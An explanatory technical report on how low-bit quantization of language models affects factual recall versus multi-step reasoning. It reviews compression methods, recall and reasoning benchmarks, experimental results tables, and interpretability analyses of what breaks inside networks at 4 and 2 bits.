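# Low-bit quantization and its effects on factual recall and multi-step reasoning

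## What quantization does, and what recall and reasoning tests measure

Quantization compresses a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, which developers commonly store at 16 bits each. Rounding every number to one of a few allowed values makes the model small enough for a laptop or a single graphics processor (GPU), but introduces small errors throughout the network. At 8 bits per number, these errors usually barely change test scores. At 4 bits the loss tends to be modest, and at 3 or 2 bits it can make the model unusable.

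Factual recall means producing a fact, such as a person's birthplace, without a source text that contains it. In multi-step reasoning, such as solving a word problem, each step uses the result of the one before. Researchers disagree about whether low-bit quantization hurts one of these more than the other, partly because they compress and score models in different ways.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

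Weights are the numbers set during training. They store what the model has learned and are the same for every user. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input, layer by layer, by multiplying that input by the weights.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To pick the next token, the network needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The software stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with the length of the text.

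At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, another word for weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB of memory. It takes about 4 GB at 4 bits and about 2 GB at 2 bits. For large models, the saving can determine whether the model runs on the available hardware. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 fill 350 GB at 16 bits, while Nvidia's B200 GPU has 192 GB. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compressed OPT-175B, an open model of the same size from Meta, to about 63 GB at 3 bits. The model's KV cache took another 9 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, so everything fitted on one 80 GB GPU, whereas the 16-bit version needed five. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need roughly five times as much cache, so people who run reasoning models often compress the cache too.

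Compression also speeds up generation, because the GPU has to read the weights from memory for every token, and on a single user's machine this takes longer than the arithmetic. Frantar and colleagues found that their 3-bit model on one GPU was about 3.25 times faster per token than the 16-bit model on five GPUs.

Weights account for most of this traffic, so it is common to compress only the weights. W4A16, for example, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and W4A4KV4 means 4 bits for the weights, activations, and key-value cache.

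### The rounding rule

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, a study of compressed reasoning models, give the usual rule. Take a block of numbers, find the largest and the smallest, and space the allowed values evenly between them. With *b* bits there are 2^b allowed values, so the gap between neighbours, the step size, is

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

and each number moves to the nearest allowed value. The error is therefore at most half a step.

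Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.3 and 0.3. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values, spaced 0.6 / 15 = 0.04 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.02. At 2 bits there are only four allowed values, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so rounding can change a weight by as much as 0.1. A weight of 0.17 becomes 0.18 at 4 bits and 0.1 at 2 bits. A weight of 0.02 also becomes 0.1 at 2 bits, which is five times its original size.

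If the same block also contains one outlier weight of 1.2, its range grows to 1.5 and the 2-bit values become −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. All the ordinary weights then round to −0.3 or 0.2.

Weights are rounded in small groups to limit the damage from outliers. Group size is the number of neighbouring weights that share one rounding scale, commonly 128. Smaller groups confine an outlier's damage to fewer weights but require storing more scales. Frantar and colleagues compressed OPT-175B to 2 bits and measured perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). The 16-bit model scored 8.34, while the compressed model scored 9.58 with groups of 128 and 8.94 with groups of 32. Including the scales, the compressed model used about 2.2 bits per weight with groups of 128 and 2.6 with groups of 32.

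### How the main methods choose the rounding

The obvious method, rounding each weight to its nearest allowed value, often works poorly because it minimizes the error in each weight rather than the error in the layer's output, which matters more. The best-known alternatives are all forms of post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training rounds the model's numbers during training so that the model adapts to the rounding, but this takes far more computation for a large model.

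GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one at a time and, after each, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error. The aim is to keep the layer's outputs on sample text as close as possible to those of the original layer.

AWQ is based on the observation that around 1% of weights matter far more than the rest. It identifies them by large activations rather than large weights, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. The scaling itself doesn't change the product, but it reduces the rounding error on the important weights.

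Activations are harder to round than weights because a few channels carry values around 100 times larger than most others, and these outliers stretch the scale as the stray 1.2 did above. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for W8A8 by dividing each channel of activations by a smoothing factor and multiplying the matching weights by the same factor. This moves part of the difficulty to the weights, so that both fit in 8 bits.

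The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. At 3 bits, nearest-value rounding raised OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.34 to about 7,300, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.68. A claim about what "3-bit models" can do is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method.

All three methods need a calibration set, a small sample of text that shows which inputs the layers typically receive. Frantar and colleagues used 128 random passages of web text, and Xiao and colleagues used 512 sentences. The content of the sample matters little for some methods, but Liu and colleagues found that it had a large effect on GPTQ. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits twice, calibrating once on Wikipedia text and once on mathematical reasoning. The version calibrated on mathematics scored 75.7% on school-level word problems, against 57.5% for the other. On graduate-level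 science questions it did no better (23.7% against 27.3%, both close to chance). With AWQ, the gap on word problems was only three points. Calibrating on mathematics can therefore make a quantized model's reasoning look better preserved at the same bit width.

### Tests of recall

The cleanest way to test recall is a closed-book question, which the model answers in its own words without a passage or answer options. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term by analogy with closed-book exams. A popular source of such questions is *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which has about 95,000 questions with answers, written by trivia enthusiasts, such as which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. Joshi and colleagues built it as a reading test with documents attached, which closed-book testing leaves out.

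Scoring is a little crude because an answer usually has to match a listed one word for word. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong on a similar test, 20 differed from the listed answer only in phrasing and another 20 were acceptable but unlisted. Exact matching therefore understates what every model knows. It biases a comparison between an original model and its compressed copy only if compression changes how the model phrases its answers, which is possible.

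LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), tests recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Its facts come mostly from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and a model is scored by how highly it ranks the right word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. The paper describes the result as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a different wording might have brought out a fact that the test missed.

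ParaRel tests whether a model's recall of a fact depends on how the prompt is worded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, with 328 phrasings for 38 of LAMA's relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" ask for the same fact. The large version of BERT, an early Google model, got 48% of facts right with the standard phrasing. At least one phrasing worked for 66% of facts, and all of them worked for only 30%. A compressed model that misses a fact under one wording may therefore still contain it.

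Closed-book recall tests seem to measure mostly stored facts rather than good guessing from the wording. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% on closed-book LAMA, and one trained on anonymized text scored 3.8%. In *NanoKnow* (2026), closed-book accuracy rose with model size. Supplying a passage with the answer, which turns the test into one of reading, raised accuracy sharply at every size.

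Multiple-choice knowledge tests measure more of a mixture of recall and reasoning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most used one, MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects, with four options each. In the original procedure, the model writes no reasoning, and its answer is the letter from A to D that it rates most probable. Some subjects, such as US foreign policy, are close to pure recall, while others, such as college mathematics, need calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the difference with GPT-3, which could list the order of operations in arithmetic but still completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

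ARC consists of 7,787 school science questions, mostly with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put the 2,590 questions that two simple text-matching programs both got wrong into a Challenge set, and the rest into an Easy set. One Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" (the answer is luster). It is unclear whether this tests recall or reasoning. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, classify ARC-Easy and MMLU as "application" of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge as reasoning, along with multi-step arithmetic. The test procedure can also vary. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes ARC-Challenge both with direct answers and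 with written reasoning, so the effect of the answer format can be separated from that of the questions' content.

### Tests of reasoning

Reasoning tests normally let the model write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and mark only the final answer. Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought.

GSM8K is the standard easy test of multi-step reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one example, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. This takes two calculations, 48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, and an error in the first makes the second wrong. Standard solutions take between two and eight calculations. The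 question contains nearly all the information needed to solve it, so GSM8K tests very little factual recall.

MATH-500 has 500 harder problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Liu and colleagues pooled the exams from 2022 to 2025 into a set of 120 problems. The set is still small. One problem counts for 0.83 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points may be luck.

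GPQA-Diamond tests both recall and reasoning. Its four-option multiple-choice questions cover graduate-level science and are designed to be hard to answer even with a search engine. They require specialist knowledge, and reasoning models work through them at length, as they do with AIME. A drop in score could therefore come from lost facts or broken reasoning.

### Three measures of damage

Points lost is full-precision accuracy minus compressed accuracy, in percentage points, where the full-precision model is the 16-bit original. Share retained is compressed accuracy divided by full-precision accuracy. Chance-adjusted accuracy rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

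adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Zhou and colleagues use this adjustment because chance is near zero for a free-form answer but 0.25 or 0.5 for multiple choice.

In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues quantized the KV cache of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to 4 bits, and its performance collapsed. The method they used handles that model's very large outliers poorly.

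| | MATH-500 (free answer, chance 0) | GPQA-Diamond (four options, chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision accuracy | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| Compressed accuracy | 1.8% | 28.8% |
| Points lost | 92.8 | 21.2 |
| Share retained | 2% | 58% |
| Chance-adjusted accuracy, before and after | 0.95 and 0.02 | 0.33 and 0.05 |

On graduate science questions, the compressed model did barely better than random guessing among four options, even though it retained more than half of its original score. Share retained therefore overstates how much of its science ability survived the failure that wiped out its mathematics. In less extreme cases each measure has advantages, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two tasks.

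### What the disagreement is about

Quantization may harm recall more than reasoning. In a closed-book test, the model has to get the answer from its weights because the question doesn't contain enough information to work it out. The answer is also usually only a few words long, which leaves no room to catch a mistake. A word problem supplies its own numbers, and a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to correct its errors.

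Reasoning could instead suffer more than recall, because errors add up across steps. Liu and colleagues describe this as the intuitive worry about compressing reasoning models. If compression cuts the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of getting every step right falls from about 98% to 96% on a two-step problem and from about 92% to 85% on an eight-step problem. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The argument depends largely on how often the model does correct its errors.

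Another possibility is that quantization affects both abilities equally, and the gap comes from something else that varies between the tests. The most obvious candidate is difficulty, since a model that only just solves a problem has less margin for rounding error than one that solves it easily. Format may also matter, because rounding error is less likely to change a multiple-choice answer than a name the model has to produce. Small models also generally lose more than large ones. In the GPTQ experiments, 3-bit quantization raised perplexity from 14.6 to 21.0 for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, but only from 8.3 to 8.7 for the 175-billion-parameter one. Comparing a small model's TriviaQA score with a large model's AIME score changes difficulty, format and model size at once.

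## Experiments on factual recall in compressed models

The simplest way to isolate the effect of compression on recall is to ask a model the same questions before and after compressing it. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT and several of its relatives, using LAMA's fill-in-the-blank sentences. Even at 8 bits, scores on T-REx, LAMA's largest set of facts, fell from 30.3% to 11.5% for the base version of BERT and from 30.5% to 4.4% for the large version.

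Newer 8-bit methods do far less damage, so most of this loss probably came from the method Namburi's team used, which rounded activations as well as weights and had no special treatment for outliers. Their more lasting finding came from separately rounding the two parts of each network layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Rounding only attention left BERT-base at 29.9%, but rounding only the feed-forward network lowered it to 16.6%. This fits the idea that feed-forward networks store most facts, but they also hold three times as many weights, so there was more to round. The team also compressed two 7-billion-parameter chat models, but tested them only on two-option questions, which are a poor test of recall.

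### Recall at 8 and 4 bits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with current methods in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They mainly tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, and compressed only the weights, using GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes, a library that rounds weights without a calibration set. The facts came from LRE, a dataset of subject-relation-object triples, such as a landmark, "is on the continent of" and the continent. The model has to supply the object given the other two. The table gives the percentage of 9,696 queries that each version answered correctly.

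| Model | Full precision | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | GPTQ, 8 bits | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25 | 63.01 | 63.22 | 60.72 | 60.10 | 60.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08 | 73.06 | 73.03 | 70.33 | 25.20 | 70.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.45 | 72.40 | 72.39 | 70.47 | 71.25 | 71.47 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.26 | 78.22 | 78.32 | 76.76 | 76.77 | 76.72 |

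At 8 bits, recall never falls by more than a quarter of a point. At 4 bits, it falls by 1 to 3.2 points in every case but one, and the 7B model loses about twice as much as the 72B model. These losses are small relative to the memory saved. The 14B model at 4 bits takes about 7 GB and still recalls more than the 7B model at full precision, which takes about 14 GB.

The exception is the 14B model under 4-bit GPTQ, which appears to lose two thirds of its factual recall. A fault in that run is more likely than a real loss, because the same quantized model did almost as well as the original on another recall test, described below.

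The losses varied across relations. Relations that the full-precision model had already mastered barely changed, while those on which it made many mistakes lost the most. A landmark's continent, a person's father or mother, and an athlete's playing position were among the worst affected. A natural explanation is that when the model scores the correct answer only slightly above the others, a small rounding error can rank another answer first.

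Quantization seems to impair recitation of longer passages more than recall of single facts. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model at 4 bits kept about 95% of its general capability but could still reproduce only a little over 70% of its memorized training sequences word for word. Some of that gap comes from requiring an exact match. With a 0.7% chance of error at each token, a model would fail on about 30% of 50-token passages.

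Compressing activations to 4 bits as well as weights lowers accuracy much more than compressing weights alone. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) tested several small models this way, after applying a rotation that spreads outliers across many numbers. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 dropped from 56.2% to 42.9% on closed-book TriviaQA, a relative loss of 24%. On CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, its score fell by only 4%. Recall therefore fell much more than reading comprehension, but CoQA was also the easier test for this model, which leaves more margin for error.

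### Questions that need two facts

Wang and colleagues also used TwoHop-Fact, a dataset that Yang and colleagues built in 2024. For example, to complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" from memory, a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then recall his mother's name. The prompt never mentions Wonder, who is the middle entity. The dataset also asks separately for the singer of the song (the first hop) and for Stevie Wonder's mother (the second hop).

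| Model | Version | First hop (%) | Second hop (%) | Both in one question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | full precision | 25.03 | 39.07 | 20.61 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.29 | 37.44 | 19.59 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 22.07 | 38.89 | 18.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | full precision | 35.23 | 40.45 | 24.72 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 32.22 | 45.19 | 23.29 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 24.69 | 35.61 | 21.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | full precision | 21.61 | 36.89 | 18.07 |
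| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 16.64 | 34.90 | 16.73 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 15.11 | 29.28 | 14.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | full precision | 15.71 | 25.09 | 9.17 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 20.11 | 34.96 | 11.14 |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 17.08 | 23.65 | 9.10 |

With 8-bit GPTQ, every score stayed within a point of the original model's. The table leaves out bitsandbytes because its 4-bit and 8-bit results are identical to two decimals for the three smaller models. Those 4-bit and 8-bit versions differed by two to three points on LRE, so it looks as if one set of results was entered twice.

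The paper highlights that quantization cut first-hop recall by as much as 30.08% and second-hop recall by 4.25% on average, which compares a worst case (AWQ on the 32B model) with an average. Averaged over the six 4-bit versions of the three smaller models in the table, recall fell by 19% on the first hop and 5% on the second. The first hop still fell more, which fits the pattern on LRE, since it was also the harder question before quantization.

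Two-hop success closely followed recall of the middle entity, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean that the two order the results identically). So when a model loses a fact, it also fails questions that depend on that fact. The table suggests no extra penalty for having to combine two facts. Under AWQ, the 14B model kept 70% of its first-hop accuracy and 88% of its second-hop accuracy. If those losses were independent, it would have kept about 62% of its two-hop accuracy, but it kept 88%. The 32B model shows the same pattern. This is probably because the models could only ever answer two-hop questions about facts they knew well, and those facts survive compression.

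The experiment tests reasoning only in a narrow sense. The model has to answer immediately, so it cannot make or catch mistakes in written steps, and it only has to work out which fact to recall next. A word problem is nearly the opposite, since it requires little recall and lets the model write out its steps. The lowest precision tested was also 4 bits, where recall of single facts has barely begun to fail. The experiment shows that recall losses carry over to reasoning that draws on memory, but not whether calculation or planning degrades faster or slower than recall.

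The 72B model, however, often improved when compressed. Its second-hop score rose from 25.1% to 35.0% under 4-bit GPTQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise can act as regularization, making a model less sensitive to small variations. Rounding may instead have changed how the model phrased its answers without adding any knowledge. The full-precision 72B model had the best score of all on LRE and the worst on TwoHop-Fact, which suggests that TwoHop-Fact partly measures phrasing. On LRE, the only improvement was six extra correct answers out of 9,696.

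### Which neurons lose influence

To locate the lost facts in the network, Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution in the 7B model as the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared these contributions before and after compression for the four relations named above. Under every method, the total contribution fell most sharply in the last two layers, in both the attention and feed-forward parts.

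They then looked at the 300 feed-forward neurons that contributed most. Compression lowered their average contribution. It also reduced the number of neurons that scored above the original model's 300th-ranked neuron, again mostly in the last layers.

They conclude that quantization erodes decisive information stored near the top of the network. The scores alone can't quite establish that, because a last-layer neuron's contribution also drops if the output it receives from earlier layers is already degraded. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to put clean intermediate results into the compressed model and see whether it recovers the correct answer.

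### Below 4 bits

The choice of method matters much more below 4 bits. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a closed-book test about entities of varying popularity. The original model answered 26.0% of questions correctly. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to 1.9% or less with GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, another weight-only method. AQLM, a method designed for very low bit widths, did best at 12.3%, less than half the original score.

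Smaller models tend to lose more factual recall under heavy compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models in GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. In a closed-book test, each model had to define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", in one sentence each. At the highest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 20% to 67% lower than their originals, while most models of about 3 billion or more lost 14% or less. Three files, all between 3 and 4 billion parameters, produced almost nothing usable. The standard 4-bit files showed no significant loss in any model of at least a billion parameters.

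The same researchers also asked the models to use each word in sentences, and the models mostly kept this ability after compression. Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small model from IBM, included the requested word 91% of the time before compression and 89% after, while its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. A user who judged the model by its fluency would miss this loss. For example, it described "dirge" as a word not recognized in English, yet wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

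Two files of the same model at the same nominal precision can also differ in factual recall. One provider's 2.6-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% of its definitions, and another provider's lost 44%.

Some 2026 models keep part of their knowledge outside the ordinary weights, in a large table indexed by short runs of tokens. These tables tolerate low precision well. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reports that rounding a DeepSeek model's table to 2 bits by the simplest method lowered its score across 40 tasks by 0.34 points, while deleting the table lowered it by 12.0 points. A 1.5-bit version scored 1.5 points lower on PopQA than a 2-bit one.

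### Rare facts and common facts

Low-bit quantization probably impairs recall of rare facts before common ones. A common fact appears thousands of times in training, so the model probably stores it redundantly, while a rare fact may appear only a few times. Most of the evidence supports this prediction, with one notable exception.

Singh and colleagues repeated their test with 100 common words, to check that definitions weren't simply a harder task than sentences. All eight models below 2 billion parameters lost more of the rare words than of the common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% on rare words and 12% on common ones. Rarity also mattered within the rare list, where LFM2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, lost 51% of the rarest third of the words it could originally define and 21% of the least rare third.

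Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured a fact's rarity by how many other models could recall it. They took four models, found the questions each answered correctly at full precision, and then rounded the activations to 4 bits. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three had given. Of the correct answers that all three others had also given, three of the models lost 6% to 9%, and the weakest lost 19%.

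Answers that no other model gets right may more often be lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance would undo. The gap remained, however, among questions on which the original model was about equally confident, at 38% to 56% versus 9% to 12%. Confidence is an imperfect sign of guessing, but this result makes it unlikely that guessing explains the whole gap.

The exception is Wu and colleagues, who grouped PopQA questions by the popularity of their subject, measured in Wikipedia page views. Popular facts remained the most accurate group after mild compression, but they kept a smaller share of their original accuracy than rare facts did. The effect was small for 4-bit quantization, where the share each group kept was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall share. It was much larger for pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them.

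Accidental corrections may partly explain why rare knowledge appears to survive compression better. Suppose the original model answers 50% of popular questions and 20% of rare ones correctly, and compression spoils a quarter of the right answers in each group while accidentally correcting 3% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 39% on popular questions, which is 78% of its starting value, and to 17.4% on rare ones, which is 87% of its starting value. The rare group keeps a larger share of its accuracy even though compression was equally likely to spoil a right answer in either group.

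That explanation must be incomplete, because the rare group on PopQA also lost the smallest share of its previously correct answers. When Wu's team removed 5% of the layers, for example, the rare group lost 19% and the other groups lost 38% to 40%. Perhaps the few rare questions a model gets right are often ones whose answers can be guessed from the subject's name. On a second dataset, Head-to-Tail, the ordering of the groups was less consistent.

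Two experiments on lookup tables found the opposite on the same PopQA questions. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), reading the table at 1 bit did the least harm on questions about the most popular quarter of subjects, in both models tested. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* found that, on a Qwen model, compression errors were less likely for more popular subjects. Popular facts may also be stored in the ordinary weights, in which case these results don't transfer directly to models without such a table.

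On balance, rare facts look more fragile, at least in small models and under heavy compression. Singh and colleagues note that Wu's models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, and they also found little damage in that range, so the two results may not conflict.

These measures of rarity are all proxies for how often a fact appeared in training. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled that frequency directly by training small models from scratch on invented biographies in which each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. One version used 16-bit arithmetic, and the other emulated NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, in both the forward and backward passes.

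The 4-bit version needed 1.32 times as many appearances per person as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text. A fact that the 16-bit model learned after 30 appearances would therefore take the 4-bit model about 40 to 46. These ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30 when both models answered at 16 bits, so slower learning, rather than rounding at test time, caused most of the extra appearances needed on the biographies alone and more than half of those needed on web text.

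The average prediction error on held-out text, the usual measure of training progress, hardly showed this. It differed between the two versions by 0.5% on the biographies alone and 2% on the mixed text. People who appeared 256 times made up half of the biography text, and both versions had thoroughly learned the facts about them.

### How many bits a fact needs

Information theory sets a minimum on the memory needed to store facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), a separate work from the 2023 BERT study with the same main title, treats facts as random, so that each question has *K* equally likely answers and gives no hint of which one is right. Storing one such answer takes log2 *K* bits. If a model has *B* bits of memory for *M* facts and *B*/*M* is below log2 *K*, it must get some of them wrong, including facts it saw in training.

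The standard formula for this setting gives the fewest bits per fact that allow an error rate *e*:

bits per fact = log2 *K* − *h*(*e*) − *e* · log2(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log2 *e* − (1 − *e*) log2(1 − *e*). With 1,024 possible answers, perfect recall takes 10 bits per fact. With only 5 bits per fact, no storage scheme can push the error rate below about 40%.

Real facts are less random than this, so they need fewer bits. The formula also describes the best possible encoding, whereas post-training quantization only rounds an existing one.

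A rough estimate suggests that a lack of raw capacity doesn't explain the loss of factual recall. An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter has 16 billion bits. At 20 bits per fact, enough to pick one answer from a million, it could hold 800 million facts if it stored nothing else. Models do store much else, but PopQA has only 14,267 questions, and the 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B failed nearly all of them under three of the four methods.

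The better explanation is that rounding disrupts how the network retrieves facts. Lu and Zhang's training experiment also supports this. A network trained with 4-bit rounding could match a 16-bit network's recall of facts it saw often enough, but it needed more repetition to do so.

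## What breaks inside the network at 4 bits and at 2 bits

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that compressed models fail in two distinct ways. In signal degradation, typical at 4 bits, the network still computes the answer much as before, but the answer's signal ends up too weak to outscore competing answers. In computation collapse, typical at 2 bits, parts of the network stop working and the answer never forms. One of the paper's several tests copies clean intermediate results from the original model into the compressed one and checks whether the right answer comes back, to find out whether rounding destroys a fact or only interferes with retrieving it. A small repair might fix signal degradation but not computation collapse.

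The team mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and repeated many of the tests on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They quantized the weights with GPTQ, using a group size of 128 and web text for calibration. The facts came from ParaRel, with one wording per relation, such as "The capital of [X] is", so that the answer is always the next token.

They kept only the facts that the full-precision model got right, 7,777 for Llama, and checked whether the 4-bit copy also got them right. Llama's 4-bit copy got 5,661 right and 2,116 wrong, a loss of 27%. The other three models lost about 12% each. These figures ignore any facts that only the 4-bit copy got right, which is partly why they exceed the net drops of one to three points that 4-bit models showed on LRE.

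### Reading the answer out of the network

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and normally outputs the one with the highest score. When it answers wrongly, the rank of the right answer shows how far off the model was. At 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed near the top, often in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model mostly produced filler such as "the" or a full stop.

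The team used a technique called the logit lens to find where in the network the right answer is lost. A model normally converts activations into word scores only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. For facts that the 4-bit model lost, the right answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but with a lower probability than in the original model, and by the last layer another word was more probable. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero at every layer. This doesn't prove that the information was gone, since a layer could hold it in a form that the conversion can't read.

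### Copying clean activations into the compressed model

In activation patching, researchers run the same prompt through the original and compressed models, replace one activation in the compressed model with the original's, and run the remaining compressed layers. If the right answer becomes more probable, those layers can still use an undamaged activation.

At 4 bits, inserting a clean activation helped most at the last token of the subject's name, in the early layers. On facts the model had lost, this raised the right answer's probability by up to about 0.2. Earlier interpretability work had found that models look up facts about a subject at this token, so the 4-bit model probably looks the fact up imprecisely but can still pass it on. At 2 bits, clean activations at the subject had no effect, which suggests that the later layers can't carry even a correct signal forward.

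In the reverse test, the team set activations to zero and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. The 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the original model, though less strongly, while the 2-bit model showed no clear pattern. The 2-bit result means little because the right answer's probability was already near zero and could hardly fall further.

### Attention, gates and the direction of the error

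Attention assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much information to take from it. Zhou and colleagues measured how spread out these weights are with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and 1 when every token gets the same. The weights were only slightly more spread out in the 4-bit model than in the original, but much more spread out at every layer in the 2-bit model. When the team repeated the test with AWQ instead of GPTQ, the 2-bit model's entropy passed 0.8 in the middle and late layers, which means those layers were close to averaging over the whole prompt.

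They also looked at the gates in the feed-forward part of these models, which are numbers that control whether each neuron's signal gets through. A positive gate lets the signal pass and a negative one blocks most of it, so an error that flips the sign switches the neuron on or off. At 2 bits, more than 30% of gates flipped. The most active neurons also changed. The original and 2-bit models' top 1% lists had an overlap score of about 0.1, which for two lists of 100 neurons means about 18 in common. With AWQ at 2 bits, nearly 80% of gates flipped in the middle layers. If gates were open as often as shut, unrelated signs would disagree only about half the time, so this looks like a systematic shift rather than random noise.

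The 4-bit model kept most gates and most of its top neurons. Even on lost facts, its feed-forward output had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original's (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). At 2 bits, the similarity was near zero.

The last of these measurements compares the error with the signal. The activations for many prompts vary mostly along a few directions, and the top 50 capture more than 90% of the original model's signal. The error is the compressed model's activations minus the original's, and it has its own top 50 directions. The overlap between the two sets is

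overlap = (1/50) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₀²)

where the σ values are the cosines of the angles between the sets. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. At 2 bits it was about 0.8, and at 4 bits about 0.3. The team concludes that the 2-bit error interferes directly with the model's main features, while the 4-bit error resembles random noise.

Both conclusions go a little too far. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random sets of 50 directions would overlap by only about 50/4,096, or 0.01. An overlap of 0.3 is far from random. At 2 bits, the activations share almost no directions with the originals, so subtracting the originals leaves nearly the whole original signal in the error, with its sign reversed. A high overlap is therefore expected whenever the signal has disappeared, and it adds little to the other evidence about how the signal disappeared.

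### Rounding a few layers at a time

To see how quickly 2-bit precision damages the model, the team rounded only the first few of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits and left the rest at 16 bits. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still got right. The last column is the average of the two groups of facts, weighted by their size.

| Layers at 2 bits | Facts that survived 4 bits | Facts lost at 4 bits | All 7,777 facts |
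|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| first 1 | 65.47 | 15.03 | 51.7 |
| first 2 | 41.65 | 5.29 | 31.8 |
| first 3 | 24.66 | 2.50 | 18.6 |
| first 4 | 10.72 | 1.04 | 8.1 |
| first 6 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

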